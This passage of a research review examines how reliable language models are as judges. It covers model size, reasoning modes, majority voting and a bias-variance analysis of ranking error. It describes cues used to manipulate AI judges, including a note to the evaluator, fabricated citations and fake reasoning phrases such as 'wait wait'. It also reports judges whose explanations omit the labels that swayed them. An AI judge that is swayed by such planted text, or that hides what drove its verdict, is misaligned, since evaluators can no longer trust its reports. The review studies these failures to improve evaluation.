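All six studies include at least two models from one family and generation, but several of the most quoted figures come from other comparisons.

| Study | Size comparison within a family | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, four sizes | The main bias figures compare Qwen3-1.7B with MiniMax |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Only two sizes |
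| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, 7B and 14B | Each judge faces different cues, and the smallest is near chance |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | The two tests favour different sizes |
| Moon and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1, 8B and 70B | The 8B judge rejects most correct programs |
| Subramanian | Kev, 0.8B, 4B and 9B | The smallest is near chance with direct choice |

This list leaves out the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini because OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes, and the two may also differ in training data and methods. The Claude pair has the same problem. The results can still help an evaluator choose between those products, but they are weak evidence about the effect of adding parameters.

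In comparisons within a model family, excluding judges that were close to guessing, larger models have a modest advantage. Qwen3-32B was more stable than Qwen3-8B when the rubric changed. LLaMA-3.1-70B kept more of its ability to judge code than the 8B model did. With a checklist, Kev 9B resisted the evaluator's note better than Kev 4B, but it did not when choosing directly. The main evidence against this advantage is that Llama 3 70B had a stronger position bias on real pairs of responses, and that error increased more for Qwen2.5-14B than for the 7B model, though those two models faced different cues.

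None of these comparisons could have revealed a curve like the one Zhao and colleagues found for content-free answers, which rose, fell and rose again over seven sizes. With two or three sizes, the result depends on which part of such a curve the researchers sampled. Yang and colleagues could look for one with their four Qwen3 models, but only up to 32B.

Models of the same size often differ more than the different sizes within these ladders do. Kev 4B and Qwen3.5-4B start from the same base model, but the evaluator's note reversed 32.2% of Kev 4B's correct verdicts with direct choice and 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's when it wrote a verdict without reasoning. Among decision models with 27 billion parameters, the rate was 17.7% for Clef, 4.7% for Perplexity's model and zero for DReX-Max.

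Susceptibility to the note has to be measured separately from ordinary accuracy. Mercury-Decide, another decision model, was right on 79.7% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 70.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5, but the note reversed 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and 2.3% of Haiku's. Haiku's overall accuracy on the test pairs rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong answer carried the note, perhaps because it treated the note as evidence against the answer.

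## Reasoning models as judges

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This training might also help a judge notice that a cue has nothing to do with quality. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step helped with this only sometimes. Many reasoning models let users turn the long reasoning ("thinking") on or off without changing the model's parameters. Comparing the same model's verdicts with thinking on and off tests the effect of reasoning better than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because those two usually differ in other ways too.

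### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used the switch on three small Qwen3 models. The judges chose between two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories: ordinary chat, chat pairs that are hard to tell apart, safety, and reasoning. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, with the same prompt in both modes. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with thinking off and then on.

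| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |
| Average | 51.9 → 62.0 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 79.1 → 89.7 |
| Computation (off = 1) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Thinking added about ten points at every size, and the 1.7B model with thinking nearly matched the 4B model without it. Putting seven worked examples in the 4B model's prompt added only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. The main exception to thinking's advantage was safety, where the 4B model reached 95.3% with a written rubric and 87.7% with thinking. The smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety with or without thinking, so thinking isn't enough when a model is too weak for the task.

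Users wait longer for a thinking model than the computation figures suggest, because the model generates its reasoning one token at a time. When Subramanian ran the newer Qwen3.5-4B on a laptop with thinking enabled, the median verdict took 117 seconds.

Jayarao and colleagues tested robustness on the 4B model only. They either changed an irrelevant detail in the prompt or had another model lengthen the worse answer, then measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The last two columns, calculated from their results, split the gain in percentage points between the Reasoning category and the rest.

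| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain on Reasoning | Mean gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% | 20 | 4 |
| "90% of people" prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% | 11 | 3 |
| Answer attributed to a named model or human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% | 10 | −1 |
| Answer attributed to a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% | 12 | 3 |
| Irrelevant story about the assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% | 12 | 2 |
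| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 7 | 12 |

Every average improved, but most of the improvement came from the Reasoning category. Excluding the length test, which covered only two categories, consistency rose by about 13 points on Reasoning and by 2 points elsewhere. Accuracy also rose most on Reasoning, from 77.1% to 96.1%. Thinking barely changed accuracy or consistency on ordinary chat.

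This raises the problem that came up with judges of different sizes, where a more accurate judge has fewer verdicts left to flip. On the Reasoning pairs, swapping the order changed 23.6% of verdicts without thinking and 3.6% with it. Each of those flips accounts for half an error, so they explain about half of the judge's errors in both modes. Thinking removed most of the errors, but the remaining ones depended on answer order about as often as before. (This is approximate, because the bias tests used a sample of 1,000 pairs.)

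Lower noise may also explain some of the gain. The judges sampled their verdicts at a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, and the researchers did not report how often a verdict changed when they repeated a prompt. A judge that was unsure about mathematics would look sensitive to every cue in the table, including the irrelevant story. The researchers also tested judges only up to 4B and measured consistency only at that size, so the results can't show whether thinking helps larger judges more or less.

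### GPT-5.6 and fabricated citations

Subramanian's decision-model study includes the same kind of comparison for a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6. Subramanian ran it with reasoning off and with medium reasoning effort, using the same grading rules. Some of the cues come from CALM, a set of bias tests that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced. For these, Subramanian sampled 150 pairs per test and used CALM's altered answers, such as a worse answer with an invented book reference or a better answer rewritten in an angry tone.

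| GPT-5.6 as a judge | Reasoning off | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy on LLMBar | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| JudgeBench verdicts changed by answer order | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Correct verdicts reversed by a note to the evaluator | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Verdicts changed by an invented book reference | 33% | 29% |
| Verdicts changed by an invented web link | 32% | 30% |
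| Verdicts changed by lengthening the worse answer | 3% | 3% |
| Verdicts changed by an angry rewrite of the better answer | 91% | 86% |
| Verdicts changed by a sad rewrite of the better answer | 79% | 69% |

Reasoning almost eliminated the effect of answer order, and greater accuracy explains only part of this reduction. Flips made up roughly a third of GPT-5.6's errors without reasoning and a tenth with it. This is the best evidence that reasoning can make a judge less sensitive to a particular cue as well as more accurate.

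Thinking did very little to reduce the effect of citations on verdicts. With 150 pairs, a difference of two to four points could easily be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking changed 31% of its verdicts in response to the book reference and 27% in response to the link, almost the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking (31% and 28%). Kev-4B, which writes no reasoning, changed only 24% and 17%.

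The roughly 30% may include verdicts that would have changed without the citation, because Subramanian did not rerun the generative judges on unchanged prompts. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) ran this check in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, using six other judges and the CALM data. Fabricated citations changed 29% of verdicts on average. Repeating an identical prompt changed about 9%, averaged over all nine of their bias tests, though Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 116 of 438 verdicts (26%) in one of these checks.

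*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts this noise. For eight judges, citations changed verdicts 8 to 18 percentage points more often than repetition did in the standard test, and 8 to 38 points more often when the citation was attached to the better answer. Noise therefore explains only some of the changes.

Casu and colleagues found that 89% of the changed verdicts moved away from the answer with the fabricated citation. This is also consistent with the larger effect of putting the citation on the better answer, since marking that answer down can turn more correct verdicts into wrong ones.

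A judge may have a decent reason to change its verdict when an answer includes an invented source, because the invented source is a defect. The test counts every change as an error, which seems a little unfair to a judge that recognised the source as fake. Subramanian reported how many verdicts changed but not in which direction, so it isn't clear how many of Opus's changes were mistakes.

The tone results are harder to excuse. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 compare the rewritten answers with the originals, and the results were nearly the same for the rewrites that both models considered unchanged in substance. Tone can matter in a chat reply, but the judges' instructions put correctness first.

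### Text that imitates reasoning

Reasoning might also create a new weakness. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones on factual content, but that phrases imitating reflection could influence their verdicts, which it called "superficial reflection bias". If a prompt contains answer A, then "wait, let me think", then answer B, the writer seems to be dropping A for B. A model trained on long reasoning full of such turns may treat B as the conclusion.

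*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, introduces a benchmark called THEATER built around the idea. It covers 17 models, ten of them reasoning models, and eight datasets with 100 pairs each. Four datasets contain human preferences or similar subjective choices, and four contain factual questions with one right and one wrong option.

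Three of the six cues are short phrases between the answers: "wait wait", "Let me think." and "However, on the second thought." The wrong answer always came second in these tests. The other three cues are longer passages, placed after both answers, that argue for the wrong one. The shallowest is a claim that most experts agree with the wrong answer, while the others contain several steps of bad reasoning or a fake reconsideration.

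In a preliminary test, the researchers put "let me think" between the options of 100 history questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy without phrase | Accuracy with phrase | Verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | yes | 53 | 48 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | yes | 70 | 64 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | yes | 86 | 84 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | yes | 57 | 60 | 74 |
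| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 77 | 81 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 82 | 85 | 95 |
| o1-mini | yes | 77 | 67 | 62 |
| o1 | yes | 89 | 83 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | no | 89 | 88 | 99 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more easily swayed, but the table supports this less well than it seems to. The second answer was always wrong, so if the phrase pushed judges towards it, nearly all the changed verdicts should have gone from right to wrong. For o1-mini, 38 verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 10 points, so about 24 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. DeepSeek-R1-70B changed 26 verdicts and became slightly more accurate.

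Changes in both directions look a lot like noise. The models ran at temperature 0.7, and the researchers did not measure how often a verdict changed without the phrase. The figures for o1 are also inconsistent, because accuracy can't have fallen by 6 points if only 4 of 100 verdicts changed.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the fairest comparison, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. The phrase changed 9 of R1's verdicts and 5 of V3's, and both models became more accurate. This is little evidence that training a model to reason makes it vulnerable to this phrase.

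The main experiment supports the claim more strongly. With the short phrases, reasoning models changed about 10 percentage points more of their verdicts than ordinary models did. On the preference data, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points in the worst cases, with o1 dropping from 79% to 65%. On factual questions, it typically fell by 2 to 9 points. Noise is less likely to explain a drop as large as o1's, because it should not systematically favour the wrong answer.

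The longer passages gave the strongest result. When a passage claimed that experts preferred the wrong answer, reasoning models kept only 40% of their verdicts on the preference data. Even a judge that guesses at random between two options agrees with itself half the time, so the claim must have pushed the models towards one answer. The models kept 60% of their verdicts when the passage was written to look like reconsideration.

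The most damaging text contained almost no reasoning, though, so it is odd to call this a weakness for imitation reasoning. That text resembles the "90% of people" claim in the Qwen3 study, which had less effect when the model used thinking.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we consider the type of question. On THEATER's factual questions, reasoning models resisted the longer passages better than ordinary models did. Qwen3's thinking helped mainly on the Reasoning pairs, and GPT-5.6's helped most on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The citation test, however, uses open-ended prompts. Reasoning seems to protect a judge when the judge has something to check. When quality is a matter of taste, more reasoning may just produce more arguments for the answer the cue favours.

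Wang and colleagues also examined reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and suggest that short cues make the models more confident and less likely to express doubt. Their three published examples give this little support. In two, the judge still reaches the right answer after the cue. In the third, it moves towards the first answer, although the cue should favour the second.

### Varying the amount of reasoning

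A model may do little reasoning even when reasoning is turned on. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on forced-choice questions at every effort setting. The model did not reason before any of its 720 answers at low effort, nor before any at medium effort. At higher settings, the share of answers with reasoning rose to 21.8%, but the model's tendency to choose by position did not change. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning affects position bias, because most answers still involved no reasoning.

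Subramanian also ran Opus 5.5 at medium effort, in an adaptive mode that lets the model decide when to think, so some of its verdicts that changed after a fabricated citation may have involved little or no reasoning. GPT-5.6 did reason, but only for about 290 extra tokens per JudgeBench verdict and 70 per LLMBar verdict, as estimated from the difference in cost at an assumed $12 per million output tokens. Qwen3.5-4B used a median of 3,319 tokens. Longer reasoning may well help GPT-5.6 with citations, but this experiment didn't test that.

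In *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b gave fewer biased answers at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, although it was answering questions designed to expose social stereotypes rather than acting as a judge. It wrote an average of 24 tokens of reasoning at low effort and 86 at medium effort. At low effort, it wrote no reasoning for at least half of the questions.

An evaluator can also ask a reasoning model to reflect again on its verdict. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* reports that this reduced biases by up to 10% on preference data and up to 16% on factual data. In the later THEATER experiments, the same method lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 8% on one preference dataset. These are the largest changes, so typical gains and losses are probably smaller.

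Reasoning effort may matter less than the choice of model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model influenced verdicts more than any other design choice in its rating and classification tasks, and recommends inexpensive settings such as low reasoning effort. That advice is sensible for simple labelling but would be a poor guide for JudgeBench, where medium effort removed more than half of GPT-5.6's errors.

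A better experiment would test one judge at several levels of reasoning effort and record how much it reasoned at each. It would also need repeated verdicts without the cue, since longer reasoning could change the noise in the verdicts as well as the bias.

### Cues that never appear in the explanation

*The Judge Who Never Admits* tested whether a judge whose written reasoning discusses only accuracy and clarity has ignored everything else, such as the date and source. Six judges, none run as a reasoning model, compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a short reason for each choice.

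In one test, researchers labeled one answer as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first answer. The other columns show how often the judge's explanation mentioned the date.

| Judge | Shift, factual | Mentioned, factual | Shift, creative | Mentioned, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
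| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative texts, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. The text was the same under both labels. A date could be a fair reason to distrust a factual answer, but it is much harder to see why changing a story's label from 1950 to 2025 should make the story better.

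Source labels had a similar effect. Judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as the work of a language model, and ranked answers with an unknown source last. On the factual pairs, they favoured answers labelled "expert" even more than those labelled as human. They mentioned the source in at most about 2% of their explanations. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani) reports the same pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

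An explanation that doesn't mention the label is only weak evidence that the judge ignored it, because a judge that relied on the label usually writes the same kind of explanation. Suppose the label decides 30% of verdicts, and the judge mentions it in 5% of those cases and never otherwise. If an explanation doesn't mention the label, the probability that the label decided the verdict falls only from 30% to about 29%.

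A judge can also be swayed by a cue that it mentions. Gemma and Qwen3 often mentioned the date on factual pairs, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points.

In this study, the judge's reply had a field for the choice followed by one for the reason, so the judge probably wrote its reason after choosing, which limits what the explanations can show. A reasoning model reasons before it gives a verdict, so its reasoning could in principle reveal more. In *BiasTrace*, acknowledgement of bias rose with reasoning effort, but only from 1.5% to 7.1%.

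In one THEATER example, DeepSeek-R1 compared two answers to a question asking for the best restaurant nearby. Its reasoning leaned towards answer B until a sentence was added to the prompt claiming that many experts preferred A. With that sentence present, the model noted the claim, wrote that it needed to "reason through it", and chose A, adding that experts probably preferred A because it was "solution-oriented". Someone who read only this reasoning might take it for an independent assessment, and would have to run the same pair without the added sentence to see what had changed.

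## Repeated votes and repeated scoring

A reasoning model spends extra computation on a single verdict. An evaluator can instead take a majority vote over several verdicts, or average several scores. Whether this helps depends on how often the judge is wrong on each input, which can't be inferred from its overall accuracy.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on an input with probability e, and an evaluator samples K verdicts independently, with K odd. The majority is wrong when at least (K + 1)/2 of the verdicts are wrong:

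majority error = Σ C(K, j) · e^j · (1 − e)^(K − j), for j from (K + 1)/2 to K

Here C(K, j) counts the ways to choose which j verdicts are wrong. With five votes and e = 0.3, the terms for three, four and five wrong verdicts are 0.1323, 0.0284 and 0.0024, which add up to 0.163. With e = 0.7, the sum is 0.837.

| Chance that one verdict is wrong | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
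| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

Voting makes the judge's more likely verdict on each input even more likely. If the judge has a 30% chance of error on half of a benchmark's items and a 70% chance on the other half, its error rate is 50% with either one vote or five, because voting reduces errors on the first half as much as it increases them on the second. But the rate at which two runs give the same verdict rises from 58% to 73%, so someone who measured only this agreement would conclude that voting had improved the judge.

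*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) also shows formally that calling a judge more times does not reduce its systematic error.

Most test sets are less evenly balanced than that example. Suppose the error probability is 0.1 on 80% of items and 0.7 on the other 20%. One vote gives an error rate of 22%, three votes 17.9% and five votes 17.4%. Eleven votes give 18.5%, and as the number of votes grows, the rate approaches 20%, the share of items on which the judge is usually wrong. Voting still reduces errors overall, but after five votes the error rate on the easy items is already close to zero, while the rate on the hard ones keeps rising.

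Voting can also make a judge both more accurate and more sensitive to a cue. If a cue raises the error probability from 0.2 to 0.4, its effect on a single verdict is 20 percentage points. A majority vote of five lowers the error rates to 5.8% and 31.7%, but the difference between them grows to 26 points. With 25 votes the difference falls to about 15 points, and it eventually disappears as votes are added, because the judge is still right more often than not when the cue is present. If a cue instead raises the error probability from below 0.5 to above it, the difference grows toward 100 points as votes are added.

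An evaluator can sometimes keep a bias from affecting every vote in the same way by changing the irrelevant feature between votes. If a judge always picks the first answer, five votes in the same order all agree, but votes split equally between the two orders cancel out and reveal the bias. This works for answer order and for labels that the evaluator controls, but not for an apology or a false claim inside the answer, because it is there on every vote.

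### How much verdicts vary between runs

Voting over repeated runs can correct a verdict only if the verdict varies between runs. To measure this variation, *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The flip rate, defined as the share of runs that disagree with the most frequent verdict, averaged 13.6%.

The average flip rate describes few of the questions well. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. One question reached 56%; rates above 50% are possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. The pairs were unusually close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges would probably be more stable on pairs with an obvious winner.

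Some of the flips may not be random. The experiment shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so a judge that chose by position would appear to change its verdict. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, with one question still at 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the hosted service runs the model. But if these runs also shuffled the answers, a judge that always chose the first one would flip on half of the runs.

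The paper then calculates how many votes it takes to match the same judge's verdict over 50 runs. A single vote matches it 86.6% of the time, three votes reach 90% and eleven reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% takes 15 votes, and 50 votes are not enough for 95%.

These figures measure only stability. The paper estimates that a 100-question benchmark would contain 13.6 "incorrect outcomes" per run, but this assumes that the judge's 50-run verdict is always correct, and the experiment had no correct answers to check it against. The experiment also covered only two small models from one company.

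Noise affects a benchmark score less than it affects an individual verdict, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their safety comparisons at temperature zero and found that between 0% and 5.7% of votes changed, depending on the judge, while win rates moved by at most 0.6 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo changed the most votes, yet its win rates moved by only 0.5 points. Adding an apology to one model's responses moved them by 15 points, so repeating the benchmark would remove only a small part of that judge's error.

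Newer judges may have even less noise for repeated votes to remove. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges read records of failed tasks and named the step at which an AI agent went wrong. One GPT-6 judge gave the same answer in all three passes on 15 of 20 records, and another did so on 19. GPT-5.5 and o3 each did so on at most 8. Because this task has many possible answers, passes can disagree more easily than in a choice between A and B, so the difference between the models is more informative than the rates.

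### Gains from voting over three runs

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for voting. Three open models judged whether summaries in the SummaC benchmark were factually consistent with their source articles. In one example, the article describes a white humpback whale swimming up Australia's east coast, while the summary says the whale was captured off the Western Isles. Each model rated every summary three times with the same prompt and settings, and once more with sampling turned off.

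The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The last column is a rough calculation of what three votes would achieve if the judge were equally likely to be right on every summary.

| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three | No sampling | Three votes, same chance on every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 | 78.1 |
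| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 89.0 |

Voting improved all three judges. For the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, the majority vote was more accurate than the best of the three individual runs. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because its single runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly as large as the gain from voting.

This comparison is better controlled than the five-vote experiment on content-free answers, because the prompt and temperature stayed the same. The run without sampling also separates the effect of sampling from that of voting. Accuracy with and without sampling differed by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy. The benefit seems to come from combining runs, with little or none from sampling itself.

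The gains were still much smaller than the last column implies. Llama achieved about half of the calculated improvement, DeepSeek a third and Qwen an eighth. The shortfall was larger for judges that were more consistent between runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that equals 1 when the runs always agree, was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen.

Haldar and Hockenmaier didn't plant any cues, so their experiment shows that voting can reduce ordinary grading errors, as it did for the rubric judges discussed earlier. The gain of one to two points is inexpensive and worth having, but an evaluator can't tell from it whether the remaining errors are concentrated on summaries that share a misleading feature.

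### Why more votes from the same judge add little

Yang and colleagues measured how far repeated verdicts are from being independent. They formed juries by sampling one judge several times at temperature 0.7. On the 419 pairs in LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. With five votes, it therefore judged about eight more pairs correctly than with one.

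The paper presents this as a case where correlated errors limit the gain, but it isn't a very good example because Qwen3-1.7B was right less than half the time. If the model had the same chance of being right on every pair, voting would lower its accuracy to 0.445 with three votes and 0.431 with five, yet its accuracy rose slightly. The one-vote score is also identical to the judge's score in the main experiment, which used a temperature of 0.1. If it comes from that run, the comparison changes both the temperature and the number of votes.

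Their estimates of correlation are more useful. Let q be the judge's chance of being right on a particular pair, and let p be the average of q over all pairs. The correlation between the errors of two votes is then

ρ = Var(q) / (p · (1 − p))

ρ is 0 if q is the same for every pair, and 1 if the judge is always right on some pairs and always wrong on the rest. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 juries and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax juries.

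These votes are correlated across the whole test set, although the software draws each one separately and the votes on any single pair are independent. If one vote on a pair is wrong, the pair is probably difficult for this judge, so the next vote on it is likely to be wrong too. At the Qwen3-1.7B judge's accuracy, correlations in the measured range mean that two votes on the same pair match about 97% to 99% of the time.

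To predict a jury's accuracy, Yang and colleagues assume that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters come from p and ρ:

s = 1/ρ − 1, α = p · s, β = (1 − p) · s

When ρ is high, α and β are small and most of the distribution's weight is near 0 and 1. Averaging the probability of a correct majority over this distribution gives the beta-binomial prediction. The following table shows this prediction for a hypothetical judge that is right on 70% of pairs.

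| Correlation ρ | Predicted accuracy, one vote | Predicted accuracy, five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.3 | 70.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Five votes would add less than one point for such a judge, even at the lower correlations of the MiniMax juries. Most of the expected gain disappears well before the votes become identical.

The beta-binomial formula fitted the observed results closely. Its median error was 0.008 on LLMBar and 0.004 on PandaLM, with no error above 0.02, compared with medians of 0.078 and 0.093 under the assumption of independence. Some of this accuracy comes from fitting, because the researchers estimated ρ from the juries' own votes. An evaluator could still collect a few repeated verdicts on a labelled sample, estimate ρ, and check whether a larger jury is worth the cost.

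High correlation is harmless on pairs that the judge always gets right, so it isn't evidence of a fault by itself. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured repeat agreement and position bias for 16 judges at temperature zero. Qwen3-8B had the highest repeat agreement on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but also the strongest position bias, with the first answer's share of wins 19 points away from 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the alpha was 0.988 and the share was 12.5 points away from 50%. Repeating either judge with the same answer order would reproduce nearly all of its position-driven verdicts.

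Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, but they overstate the pattern when they describe the most reproducible judges as among the least valid. Only two of the 16 judges had both very high repeat agreement and a bias above 10 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a repeat agreement of 0.977 with a deviation of only 3.8 points. Repeat agreement is a poor indicator of position bias, so an evaluator has to measure both.

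Consistent mistakes are also common when models answer questions instead of judging answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of models on four sets of financial questions, changing each question in ways that should not affect the answer. Sixty percent of all wrong answers came from questions on which the model was at least 80% consistent, and in 77.7% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to every version. Any check based on agreement alone would therefore miss nearly half of the mistakes.

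### Splitting ranking error into bias and variance

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) measures how much error remains as a judge uses more computation. A model writes many solutions to a problem, then scores them itself over repeated rounds. The researchers average each solution's scores and pair every correct solution with every incorrect one. For each pair, let Z be 1 if the incorrect solution scores at least as high as the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The chance of misranking the pair, p, is the probability that Z is 1.

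Because Z can only be 0 or 1, Z² equals Z. Adding and subtracting the square of the average then splits the error in two:

E[Z] = (E[Z²] − E[Z]²) + E[Z]²

p = p(1 − p) + p²

The first term on the right is the variance, which is largest when the judge misranks a pair half the time. The second is the squared bias, measured against the ideal value of zero. A pair misranked 90% of the time contributes 0.09 in variance and 0.81 in squared bias.

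Applied to the earlier benchmark of easy and hard items, this split shows what a vote changes even when accuracy stays the same.

| | Average error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote (error 0.3 on half, 0.7 on half) | 0.500 | 0.290 | 0.210 |
| Five votes (error 0.163 on half, 0.837 on half) | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.136 |

Bias here means any tendency to misrank a pair, whatever the reason. Even a pair misranked 30% of the time contributes 0.09. Voting or averaging would usually correct that pair, so some of the measured bias can be removed this way. Ties also count as errors. If a judge always gives both solutions 10 out of 10, p is 1 and the pair counts as pure bias, even though the judge never scored the wrong solution higher.

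#### Estimating the two parts from 20 repetitions

The true p is unknown, so Buvanesh and colleagues run the whole scoring procedure 20 times at each level of computation. The estimate p̂ is the share of those runs that misrank the pair. Squaring p̂ directly would overestimate the bias, because random variation in p̂ raises its average square:

E[p̂²] = p² + p(1 − p)/20

They correct for this by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/19 from p̂² to estimate the squared bias, and by multiplying p̂(1 − p̂) by 20/19 to estimate the variance. If a pair comes out wrong in 6 of 20 runs, p̂ is 0.3. The squared bias is then 0.09 − 0.011 = 0.079 and the variance is 0.221. The two still add up to 0.3. Averaging over all pairs gives the totals for the problem.

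These 20 repetitions are separate from the repeated scoring itself. If the procedure averages ten rounds of scores, the researchers run all ten rounds 20 times to see how much the final ranking still varies. The amount of computation the procedure needs depends on the number of rounds.

#### What happened as computation increased

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, with 128 solutions to each problem in contest mathematics, programming and puzzles. In each round, the researchers' method, SCORPIO, shuffles the solutions into groups of four and asks the model to score the solutions in each group together. It then averages each solution's scores across rounds.

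Variance kept falling with more rounds, while squared bias fell at first and then levelled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds, variance dropped by 19–28%, but squared bias changed by no more than 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error.

The early fall in bias follows from its definition. Even if the correct solution has the higher long-run average score, noise can rank it below the incorrect one when there are only a few rounds. Averaging more rounds corrects these misrankings, which lowers p and therefore p². If the incorrect solution has the higher long-run average, more rounds make the misranking more certain.

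Buvanesh and colleagues project that squared bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error. They fit the variance to the curve a + b/√M, where M is the number of rounds, and combine its limit, a, with the squared bias measured at 20 rounds. The curve fits the data very well, but the limit lies far beyond the tested range, and the bias might still change a little. The measured share of 66% to 87% is more reliable. Both figures are shares of the remaining error and don't measure its size.

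Across the six combinations of model and task, SCORPIO selected a correct solution 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than the 128 solutions included one. In a smaller test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight attempts at each computer task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt.

One mathematics problem shows why scoring solutions in groups can help where repeatedly scoring a single solution does not. The task is to find the smallest value of xyz, and the correct answer is 1/576. Many of the model's solutions assumed that x, y and z were greater than 1, although the problem only requires them to be positive, and answered 576. When gpt-oss-20b scored one of these wrong solutions in isolation, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts. When it scored the solution in groups of four, it gave a 1 or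 2 in 17 of 20 attempts. Seeing the other answer led the model to identify the unjustified assumption. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

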